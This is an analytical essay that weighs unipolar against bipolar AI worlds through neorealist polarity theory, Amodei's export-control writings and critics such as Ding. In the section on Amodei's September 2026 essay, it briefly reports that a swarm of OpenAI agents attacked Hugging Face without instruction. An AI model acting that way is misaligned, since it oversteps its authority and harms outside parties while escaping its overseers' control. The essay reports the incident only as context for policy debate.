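# Unipolar or bipolar: which AI world would be safer? The export-control essay and polarity theory

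## What do "unipolar" and "bipolar" mean, and what counts as stable?

In international relations, polarity is the number of top-ranking states, or poles, in the international system. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over which kind leads to the least war, and the same question now applies to AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on his personal site that American controls on chip exports would determine whether a world with very powerful AI is unipolar, led by the United States and its allies, or bipolar, shared with China. He favoured a unipolar world. Whether that would be safer depends partly on what "safer" means, and the scholars' own word, "stable", has at least three meanings.

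### Poles

*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual definition of a pole. A pole is a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get what they want, and that also excels in every component of state capability, namely population and territory, natural resources, the economy, military might and competent institutions. The list comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* set the terms for most of the later debate. A system is unipolar only if one state has a wide lead in all these categories at once. The paper's example is the United States in 2006, which had roughly a quarter of the world's GDP and 46 per cent of its military spending.

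On that test, scholars largely agree about the past. Before 1945 the system was multipolar, with four or more poles. By about 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union qualified, which made it bipolar. Some writers end the bipolar period in 1989, when Moscow gave up control of Eastern Europe, and others in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. The world then became unipolar, but scholars dispute whether it still is. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that China's rise has made it bipolar again, while *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, an article that looks mainly at military reach, concludes that it is still unipolar.

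### Anarchy, balancing and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their promises. The term does not imply chaos. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Twenty years later Russia seized Crimea, and no court or police force could make it keep its promise.

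Neorealism, which Waltz founded, is the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power shape how states behave more than their regimes or leaders do. A neorealist would expect the United States and Russia to have become rivals after 1945 even without a communist government in Moscow, because each was the only state strong enough to threaten the other.

Neorealists most expect states to balance, which means to counter a stronger state. A state can balance internally, by building up its own power, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. It can also balance externally, through alliances, as the French Republic and the Russian autocracy did when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. States do not always balance, though. Some side with the stronger state, which scholars call bandwagoning. Mussolini did this when he brought Italy into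 the war beside Germany in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. Others leave resistance to somebody else, which is called buck-passing. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all did some of this over Hitler in the 1930s. When one state has preponderance, a lead so large that no rival or likely coalition can match it, balancing may be hopeless.

Balancing is related to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and provoke a response, so everyone spends more and nobody is better protected. In the 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow. American planners saw this as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and partly for that reason the United States put several warheads on each missile, which left Soviet cities and silos more exposed than before.

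A hegemon is a leading state that also sets rules which others follow. The term describes influence, whereas "unipolar" describes only how power is distributed, so a state can be a hegemon without being a unipole. After 1945, for example, the United States wrote much of the rulebook for trade and currencies in the West and was a hegemon there, although the world had two poles. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, uses "hegemon" more strictly, for a state that can control the external behaviour of all the others. In his usage, a hegemon would end anarchy, while a unipole leaves it in place, and other states keep a good deal of freedom and use it on the matters they care about most.

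### Three things that "stable" can mean

Monteiro traces how Waltz changed his definition of "stable." In 1964 Waltz counted a system as stable if it lasted and adjustment within it was peaceful. By 1979 he required only durability, and in 1993 he wrote that conflating peace with durability had been a mistake. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, included peace again and claimed that American primacy was both durable and peaceful. Monteiro dropped the term "stability" and wrote about durability and peacefulness separately.

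A system can be stable in the sense that it lasts, that its great powers do not fight each other, or that it has little war of any kind. The multipolar system did very well by the first measure, since Europe had several great powers during the Napoleonic Wars and still had several at the start of the Second World War. It did terribly by the other two, as those wars show. The bipolar system lasted some four decades without a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions.

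Even the second claim for the Cold War depends on who counts as a great power. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950. Waltz left China off his list of great powers for the period, so by his count no great-power war took place. Lind's list, drawn from the work of J. David Singer and Melvin Small, includes China, which makes the Korean War a great-power war.

A war between great powers needs at least two of them, so a unipolar world cannot have one, as Monteiro grants. "No great-power war" is therefore true by definition for as long as the world stays unipolar. It doesn't show how hard it is to keep the world unipolar, or how violent that world is in other respects. Writing in the winter of 2011/12, Monteiro counted four interstate wars involving American forces since the end of the Cold War (Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq), and found that the United States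 had been at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The count shows that the second meaning of stability can hold while the third fails. It does not show that unipolarity caused the wars, and Monteiro himself says that the period is too short to test a theory of structure.

A system can also be peaceful without being durable. If Lind is right that China is already a second pole, unipolarity lasted about a generation, though it passed without a great-power war.

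### Measuring power

To say that a state is in the top rank, one needs a measure. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that a long-running academic project maintains and that now covers 1816 to 2022. The index uses six quantities:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
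- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military expenditure

For each quantity, the compilers calculate every state's share of the world total for that year. A state's CINC is the plain average of its six shares. A state with 30 per cent of the world's military spending, 20 per cent of its steel and 10 per cent of each of the other four would score (0.30 + 0.20 + 4 × 0.10) / 6 = 0.15. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the highest on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool that loads the data.

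Three of the CINC's six items are headcounts, all six carry the same weight, and none measures how advanced an economy is. Lind points to the resulting rankings, in which the Soviet Union overtakes the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically. China comes close to parity with the United States in the 1980s, and India is the world's third power in 2007, well ahead of Germany, France and Britain. A lead in computing would barely affect a country's score, except through the electricity it consumed and any change in the defence budget.

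Lind works backwards from the great powers that historians and political scientists already agree on for 1820 to 1990, comparing each of them, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time. This gives seventy-six comparisons for the economic measures. The middle half of the great powers had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's GDP, and the median was 27 per cent. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 per cent of American GDP and kept up a worldwide rivalry for decades. So a challenger can be very far from parity and still count as a great power, and the danger may begin well before it catches up.

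Other writers set thresholds for whole systems. The article on US–China polarity reports one set from the political scientist William Thompson, stated as shares of the power available in the system:

| System | Thompson's threshold |
|---|---|
| Unipolar | one state holds more than 50% |
| Bipolar | two states together hold at least 50%, and each holds at least 25% |
| Multipolar | three or more states hold at least 5% each, and none holds more than 25% |

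These definitions leave gaps and overlaps. A system in which one state held 40 per cent and no other held more than 10 would fit none of the three rows, and a system in which two states held 55 and 30 per cent would fit two. The results also depend heavily on what the percentages measure. Thompson uses energy consumption, energy consumption per head, and the aircraft, ships and missiles that carry force over long distances. If he had used GDP, a Soviet economy at 44 per cent of the American one could have reached his 25 per cent bar only if the American economy had made up more than half of the world's, and then the Cold War would also have counted as unipolar.

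Partly for reasons like these, some scholars define poles by military power and treat wealth and technology as the means of sustaining it. They can point to the 1930s, which are generally called multipolar even though the United States had 35 per cent of world manufacturing in 1937, against 14 per cent for the Soviet Union and 11 per cent for Germany. Similarly, the American share of world GDP was larger in 1945 than it has been this century, but the years that followed are usually called bipolar because the Soviet army could hold American power in check. I find this definition a more convincing account of how historians use the word than the requirement that a pole excel at everything, a test the Soviet Union arguably never passed.

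### Why a lead in AI does not make a pole

Compute is the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can design and fewer can manufacture, so a government that controls the supply has some influence over who builds the models. US chip export controls are based on this idea. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the US government has revised the rules several times since.

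Such controls can directly affect AI polarity, the number of states or blocs able to build and run the most capable AI. Polarity in the older sense concerns overall power rather than one capability, so a state can lead in an important technology without being the only pole, or be a pole without leading. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but Monteiro does not class those years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union missed most of the revolution in computing but remained a pole until nearly the end.

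On either definition, a lead in AI would affect whether a state is a pole only through the state's other capabilities. If a pole must excel in every category, AI can at most contribute to several of them. If a pole is a military great power, AI matters to the extent that it can be turned into usable force, and how quickly and completely that would happen is an open question. A world could have one leading AI power and two military poles, or two leading AI powers and one military pole.

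Polarity theorists count states, but the leading side in Amodei's unipolar world is a coalition. In 2020 the only two companies making the most advanced chips were TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Waltz thought of a pole as a state with global interests that it could look after unaided, even if it welcomed help. The United States does not obviously fit that description if its lead in AI depends on factories in Taiwan.

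## What does the export-control essay argue, and what does it assume?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American models on some tasks and had apparently cost much less to build. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, fell by about 17 per cent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that American export controls mattered more than they had a week earlier, although R1's success under them had made them look pointless. Most of his essay is about what it costs to train AI. He discusses the unipolar and bipolar worlds in two short passages near the end.

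### From chips to two worlds

Amodei first argues that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. For example, he says, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If training becomes twice as efficient, the 40 per cent model costs only $5 million. He says that developers spend the saving on a better model, because a better model is worth so much more to them. He guessed that such improvements cut the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's low cost fit that trend, since its model matched American ones that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek was not short of chips. According to press reports, it had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American developers had only two or three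 times as many.

He forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would definitely have the chips, he argued, but China's own chips could not compete any time soon, so China would have to buy or smuggle American ones. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and that the controls would therefore do more than anything else to decide which of two worlds came about.

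Amodei argues that if China gets the chips, both it and the United States will have powerful models and the world will be bipolar. He does not expect parity to last. He thinks it likely that China could put more talent, capital and focus into military uses of AI, which, together with its industrial base, could give it a commanding lead in everything. If China does not get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have the models, and the world will be unipolar, at least for a time. AI systems can help build better AI systems, so a short lead might grow into a lasting one.

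Amodei objects to the bipolar world because he fears it would become a unipolar world led by China, not because he fears the two AI powers would fight each other. He uses "stable" in the first of its three senses, whether the system lasts, and leaves open how violent the bipolar world would be in the meantime. The outcome he fears and the one he hopes for are both unipolar, so he is mostly choosing which state leads.

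The export-control essay hedges nearly all its claims about where the two worlds lead. The unipolar world comes about "at least temporarily", it is "unclear whether the unipolar world will last", and there is only "the possibility" that a lead becomes durable. The essay is much more definite about how the world gets there. American companies will "definitely" have the chips, and export controls are the "only" thing that can stop China from having them. A reader who accepts its whole account of chips would therefore still know very little about what kind of peace would follow.

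In a footnote, Amodei says the goal is to prevent China and other authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that these states should still benefit from AI in science, medicine and quality of life. This fits awkwardly with his main text, which raises the prospect of a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies. Such a lead comes close to dominance, and he does not discuss how the leading side might use it.

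### The premises behind "safer"

Nowhere in the essay does Amodei claim that the unipolar world would be more peaceful. He does not discuss balancing, preventive war or nuclear weapons, although China has had the bomb since 1964. The nearest he comes is a closing remark that the Chinese government has behaved aggressively abroad and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI. This is a claim about deterrence, namely that American superiority restrains Beijing and parity would remove the restraint. To get from there to "a unipolar AI world is safer", one has to add at least five premises:

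1. The controls work. China stays well short of millions of chips for as long as it matters, and does not get the same result by renting chips abroad or by copying American models.
2. The lead turns into military power. Better models become better weapons, intelligence and logistics before the lead runs out.
3. Rivals neither catch up nor strike. In particular, no rival starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later.
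4. The leader uses its power with restraint.
5. Allies stay aligned. The leading coalition needs the Netherlands for chipmaking machines as well as Taiwan for chips, and its members could change their minds.

Amodei argues at length for the first premise and briefly for the second, when he predicts extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He assumes the other three. The second and third are in tension, because the faster a lead in AI becomes usable force, the more a rival has to fear from waiting. If AI reaches armies slowly, Beijing has little reason to strike, but Washington also gains little from its lead. A supporter of the unipolar world needs a lead large enough to deter China without alarming it into acting first.

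If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. They are not really independent, and a world in which one of them failed might still be safer than a bipolar one. But confidence in export controls is not enough to support the claim.

### What Amodei wanted the lead for

Three months before the export-control essay, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei had gone further. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would find it better to accept the offer than to compete with a stronger opponent. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year in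 which the Soviet Union dissolved. This is an argument about peace, since the rivals would give up a contest they could not win, and it comes closer than anything in the January 2025 essay to the claim that unipolarity is safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a blunter case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, perhaps even against nuclear-armed states, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to build it first. He too wanted a comfortable lead, partly because a close race would leave no time for safety work, and expected the leader to offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms.

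In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei gave a different reason for wanting a lead. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can risk slowing down, and anybody who proposes a safety law in Washington will hear that China will jump ahead. He called that objection "absolutely correct". He argued that if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its systems safe and keep an eighteen-month lead. One law can bind OpenAI, Google and Meta, he said, but no law binds both Washington and Beijing, which he called "Hobbesian international anarchy". He thought two years was the largest feasible lead. After that he expected some form of international governance, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it from a position of strength.

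In that interview, "safer" mostly means fewer AI accidents, which is different from fewer wars. An American lead could give engineers time to test their models but also frighten Beijing into an arms build-up. Or it could discourage Chinese aggression while American companies, which also compete with each other, used none of the extra time for testing.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei addressed some of what he had left out a year before. He was not confident that nuclear deterrence would protect a country from a rival with much better AI, because such AI might help to find missile submarines or to attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He also counted democratic governments and AI companies among those that might abuse the technology. As Semafor summarised it, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough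 to avoid catastrophe.

The claim about chips changed first. In January 2025 the essay called export controls the "only" thing that could keep China from the frontier. By December Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, made the weaker claim that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes several ways around the controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which American law does not prevent because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that such access worried him less, since the owners could cut it off at once.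 Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet it says American models are ahead by "at least several months". If such a large gap in chips produces a lead of only months in models, then either the workarounds matter a great deal, as Anthropic believes, or chips matter less than the January 2025 essay supposed. Anthropic thinks that if the United States closes the loopholes, it and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

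The same paper contains the company's most direct claims about stability. Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing" and, in the scenario it prefers, describes an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It makes the deterrence claim in a single sentence, without argument. It objects to a close race mainly because companies would release models too early and governments would hesitate to regulate, which are again concerns about accidents. It does address the premise about allies, predicting that a commanding lead would make the United States a more attractive partner, so that the lead and the coalition strengthen each other. Scholars of polarity would call this bandwagoning.

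A month later, Amodei made his strongest claim for the military value of a lead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggesting that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Beijing believed that, it would have good reason to fear falling that far behind, but he does not discuss how it might respond. He did propose limits on the leader: autonomous weapons should be accountable to courts and legislatures, governments should not use them at home, and members of the democratic coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression. These rules mostly protect citizens from their own governments and would do little to restrain a leading state abroad. The coalition would, however, admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world eventually.

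In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. In February 2025 he had thought the evidence of danger too weak to make two superpowers pause. Now he wanted the democracies to attempt coordination with China in four steps, which run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. His model for a limit on self-improvement was SALT, the arms-control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise concludes that Anthropic's separate proposal for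 a verified pause would work only if both the United States and China took part.

Amodei still wanted to keep the lead. He wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a second part, published on 30 November, he again rejected a pause, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

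The lead he now describes is smaller. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly write-up of the second part, reports him as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In 2025 he wanted to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety, a quarter of the total. Six months would be between half and all of the lead he now describes.

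### What the critics dispute

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the May 2026 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He mainly disputes the premise that a lead in AI quickly becomes military power. Anthropic had claimed that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes. They also had to reorganise their own work around supervising it,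 and an army would have far more to reorganise.

Ding's second point is a stronger objection to the January 2025 essay. Amodei feared a bipolar world because he thought that if both countries had equally good AI, China would make better military use of it. Ding thinks the reverse is more likely. China has strong cloud-computing companies, yet its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and in a forthcoming paper he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between industry and the military. Business adoption of cloud computing is weak evidence about an army, so Ding's argument depends heavily on the second finding. If that finding holds up, Amodei loses his main reason for expecting a bipolar world to tip towards China, and with it much of his case against that world.

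Ding also mocks the forecasts. Amodei expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, the date had moved to 2028 in Anthropic's paper, and Ding jokes that it is always two years away. This is the weakest part of his critique, because a slip of about a year is small and the original window does not close until the end of 2027. One reader replied under the post that Ding does not take seriously the chance of very fast progress through recursive self-improvement. Ding had briefly granted that AI might differ from earlier technologies in this respect, and Amodei has since reported that the acceleration has begun. But Ding is describing the time an army needs to buy equipment, retrain people and change its plans, which faster progress in the laboratory does not by itself shorten.

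Amodei and Ding disagree largely about timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. Ding thinks that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China's catching up is the central problem, because the controls give it a reason to build a chip industry that later controls could not restrict. He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI itself safer. He cites a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors raise the danger at low levels of capability and lower it at high ones, provided teams keep their progress private. And he thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if the two sides later wanted to use the chips to verify an agreement.

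Other critics reject the idea that there are only two possible worlds. 404 Media, a technology news site, objected in 2025 that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only options. Ding makes a similar objection, noting that Perplexity, an American AI company, offers its subscribers a model made by Moonshot, a Chinese one. Both of Anthropic's scenarios require two separate national systems, which may never exist in that form.

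This literature also relies heavily on the word "authoritarian", which describes how a government treats its own people rather than how aggressive it is toward other states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepted that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. That is a good reason to want the Chinese Communist Party to have less power, but it is not evidence that a unipolar world would have fewer wars. In the 2025 essay he says that China has behaved aggressively, but he gives no examples and does not compare its behavior with the American record since 1991.

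A policy can also improve national security, the safety of one state, while harming international security, the safety of all states. An American lead could make Americans safer while making a war over Taiwan more likely or smaller states easier to coerce. Amodei argues mostly about national security, but judging which world is safer requires considering both.

The New Indian Express finds a contradiction in the September essay, where Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article relies on a game-theoretic preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply shrinks. The newspaper criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to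 chips and one sentence to sharing accident data with Beijing. Amodei could answer that a wider lead would allow the United States to slow down. That is consistent, but it works only as long as China cannot close the gap.

It also leaves out the security dilemma. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The public reaction to the September essay was hostile. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, reported that Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do, but it shows how easily a proposal for joint restraint can be read as containment when it comes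 with tighter chip controls. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a similar complaint about tone and calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei described it as a "grave danger".

Amodei's best reply is the offer he has made since 2024 to share the benefits of AI. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent out their models to China for work on cancer drugs or energy and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or tracking submarines. That would give Beijing something to gain from an American lead. But the companies or the US government could withdraw the offer at any time, because under anarchy nobody could make them keep it.

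## Why did neorealists think a world of two great powers is stable?

Amodei treats a bipolar world as the outcome to avoid, but during the Cold War the best-known neorealists thought two was the safest number of great powers. Earlier theorists of the balance of power had generally preferred several, because the others could combine against any one that grew too strong. Haas (1970) credits Morton Kaplan, an American political scientist, with turning this preference into a systematic theory. Waltz disagreed with that view, and by 1964 he could point to almost twenty years in which the United States and the Soviet Union had quarrelled over nearly everything without going to war with each other.

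### How two powers restrain each other

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that a world with two great powers has no peripheries. Each has only one rival that can threaten its survival, so each watches that rival everywhere and reacts early. For example, within a year of the Soviet Union launching the first satellite in October 1957, the United States had created a space agency and a military research agency. Waltz also counted the constant crises of the Cold War in favour of bipolarity, since a crisis showed that one side was resisting a change the other wanted, and he preferred a large crisis now to a small war later.

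Two great powers also cannot pass the buck, because neither has another great power to leave a threat to. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, France looked to Britain, and Britain did nothing. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, only the United States could have organised the airlift, and American leaders knew it. Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, relied heavily on this point in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He argued that a threatened state balances promptly when it cannot leave the job to another state, and that aggressors can see this in advance.

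This balancing is mostly internal, which makes it more reliable because each power depends mainly on its own forces and not on allies who may change sides. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined their enemies in 1915. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States more than tripled its defence budget in about three years, and the Soviet Union could judge the result without having to guess which countries would fight on which side.

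Allies matter less to great powers when there are only two. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared 1914 with the Suez crisis of 1956. In 1914, Germany followed its weaker ally Austria-Hungary into a quarrel with Serbia because, if Austria-Hungary collapsed, Germany would face France and Russia almost alone. Scholars call this chain-ganging. In 1956, the United States opposed the British and French invasion of Egypt and put financial pressure on Britain until the two withdrew. It could do so because neither ally was essential to its survival.

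Waltz's last argument concerned miscalculation. With five great powers, a government has to estimate how strong each of the others is and which of them will stand together. Waltz (2000) still held that these uncertainties multiply as the number of powers grows, and that the cohesion of coalitions is especially hard to judge. In 1914, for example, German leaders did not know whether Britain would fight. Waltz thought the typical mistake in a two-power world is overreaction, such as spending too much on arms or fighting for a place of little value. He considered this the lesser evil because it wastes money and may cause limited wars, whereas miscalculation can lead to a general war.

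Some of these arguments conflict. If losing an ally hardly affects the balance, a superpower has little reason to fight over small countries, but if there are no peripheries, it has to resist everywhere. The Korean War shows the difficulty. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the line he said American forces would defend. Stalin approved the North's invasion, probably expecting the Americans to stay out, but they entered the war within days. Their response fits Waltz's argument that there are no peripheries, but the war began with the kind of misjudgement he thought two powers would seldom make.

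### Counting the pairs

Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future*, published in 1990 as the Cold War was ending, added that the number of possible wars between great powers depends on how many pairs of them there are. Each of *n* great powers can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers form one pair, and five form ten.

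Smaller states add more pairs that could go to war. Suppose that each of these worlds also has ten minor powers, any of which might fight a great power. The two-power world then has 20 such pairs and the five-power world has 50. Adding the pairs of great powers brings the totals to 21 and 60. Mearsheimer also thought that the two superpowers would tightly control their smaller allies, which would make some of those pairs less likely to fight.

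Having more pairs of great powers could greatly increase the risk of war. If every pair had a 1 per cent chance of going to war in any given year, and the chances were independent, a single pair would have about a 67 per cent chance of staying at peace for forty years, while the chance of ten pairs all staying at peace would be less than 2 per cent.

But this assumes that a pair is equally dangerous in both worlds. If the one pair in a bipolar world had a 10 per cent chance of war each year, it would be about as dangerous as all ten pairs in the multipolar world combined. Waltz's opponents argued in 1964 that a lone pair would be much more hostile.

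Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that a government has limited attention, and that two states are unlikely to go to war unless each gives the other a substantial share of it. In a two-power world, each power gives its one rival all the attention it has for other great powers. In a five-power world, a power that divided this attention evenly would give each of the others a quarter. If a quarrel serious enough for war required a third, no two of the five powers would reach that level.

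They made a similar argument about arms races. When there are only two powers, each has to assume that every new weapon the other builds is meant for it. With five, a state can reasonably assume that some of its neighbour's weapons are meant for others, so it does not need to match every increase, and the race slows down. Rivals can also share an ally. In the 1880s, Austria-Hungary and Russia were rivals in the Balkans, but both had agreements with Germany, which had strong reasons to keep them from fighting.

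Waltz and his critics agreed that two powers would watch each other closely. He thought this kept them careful, while Deutsch and Singer thought it fed their hostility. Deutsch and Singer's model assumes that states spread their attention fairly evenly, but they often don't. Before 1914, for example, French generals planned mostly for a war with Germany. Deutsch and Singer also accepted that systems with many powers break down in the long run, although they expected tight two-power systems to break down sooner.

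A third power may not help much either. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which draws on cases from the ancient Mediterranean and early China, finds that systems with three powers are more prone to great-power war than systems with two or with many. This is evidence against the idea that each extra power makes the world safer. The study also counts China, Russia and the United States as today's poles. If so, comparing two powers with many leaves out the present world.

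### Two against many, or two against one

These scholars were all comparing two powers with several. Waltz wanted to explain why the decades after 1945 had gone better than the decades before, and neither period had a single dominant state. Amodei compares two AI powers with one, so a reader could accept Waltz's whole case against multipolarity and still not know which of Amodei's worlds to prefer.

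The pair count favours a world with one great power. With *n* = 1, the formula gives zero pairs of great powers, which is true by definition, as Monteiro grants. With ten smaller states, there are ten pairs in which a great power might fight a minor one, compared with 21 pairs that include a great power in the bipolar world. But the count doesn't measure how likely each pair is to go to war, and a dominant state has no equal to discourage it from using force. The wars that the United States has fought since 1991 were against minor powers.

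The arguments about watching and buck-passing, by contrast, depend on a second great power to hold the first in check. In a unipolar world, any state that wanted to resist the leader would have to find partners, and each partner would be tempted to leave the work to the others. Waltz saw the same weakness in multipolar balancing, but he expected these states to overcome it eventually and balance against the United States.

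The conclusion also depends too much on how stability is defined. Deutsch and Singer counted a system as stable only if it kept its essential features, most of its members survived, there was no large-scale war and no single nation became dominant. By that standard a unipolar world is unstable however peaceful it is. So when a work from the 1960s discusses stability, readers can't assume the writer would have called an American-led AI world safe, or unsafe, on the grounds that matter to Amodei.

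Mearsheimer's theory comes closest to supporting what Amodei wants. He argued in 2001 that a great power in an anarchic world is safest when it dominates its own region and no rival dominates another. On that view, the United States has good reason to keep China from matching it in AI. But that is a reason based on American security, and Mearsheimer still thought the system as a whole was most peaceful with two great powers of roughly equal strength, neither with much hope of dominating the other. So the policy that makes sense for each power could destroy the balance that keeps both out of war.

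### The Cold War as a test

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the most dangerous test of the two-power system, and in some respects it went as Waltz would have expected. The two superpowers settled it between themselves. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without telling the Turkish government. Neither ally could drag its patron into a war, and both superpowers knew that the decisions were theirs to make.

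The crisis supports Waltz's claim about miscalculation much less. Khrushchev thought he could put the missiles in place before the Americans noticed and that Kennedy would then accept them. American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet force of about 42,000 troops on the island. It also did not know that they had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The two governments had watched each other closely for seventeen years and still made serious mistakes about what the other had and what it would do.

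The peace between the superpowers also depended on where they fought. They armed opposing sides in Angola. American soldiers fought an army with Soviet weapons in Vietnam, and Soviet soldiers later fought guerrillas with American weapons in Afghanistan. Waltz thought the United States had little at stake in Vietnam, and he classed such wars as overreaction, which he called the "lesser evil." That judgment is harder to accept in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the wars were fought, than in Washington or Moscow.

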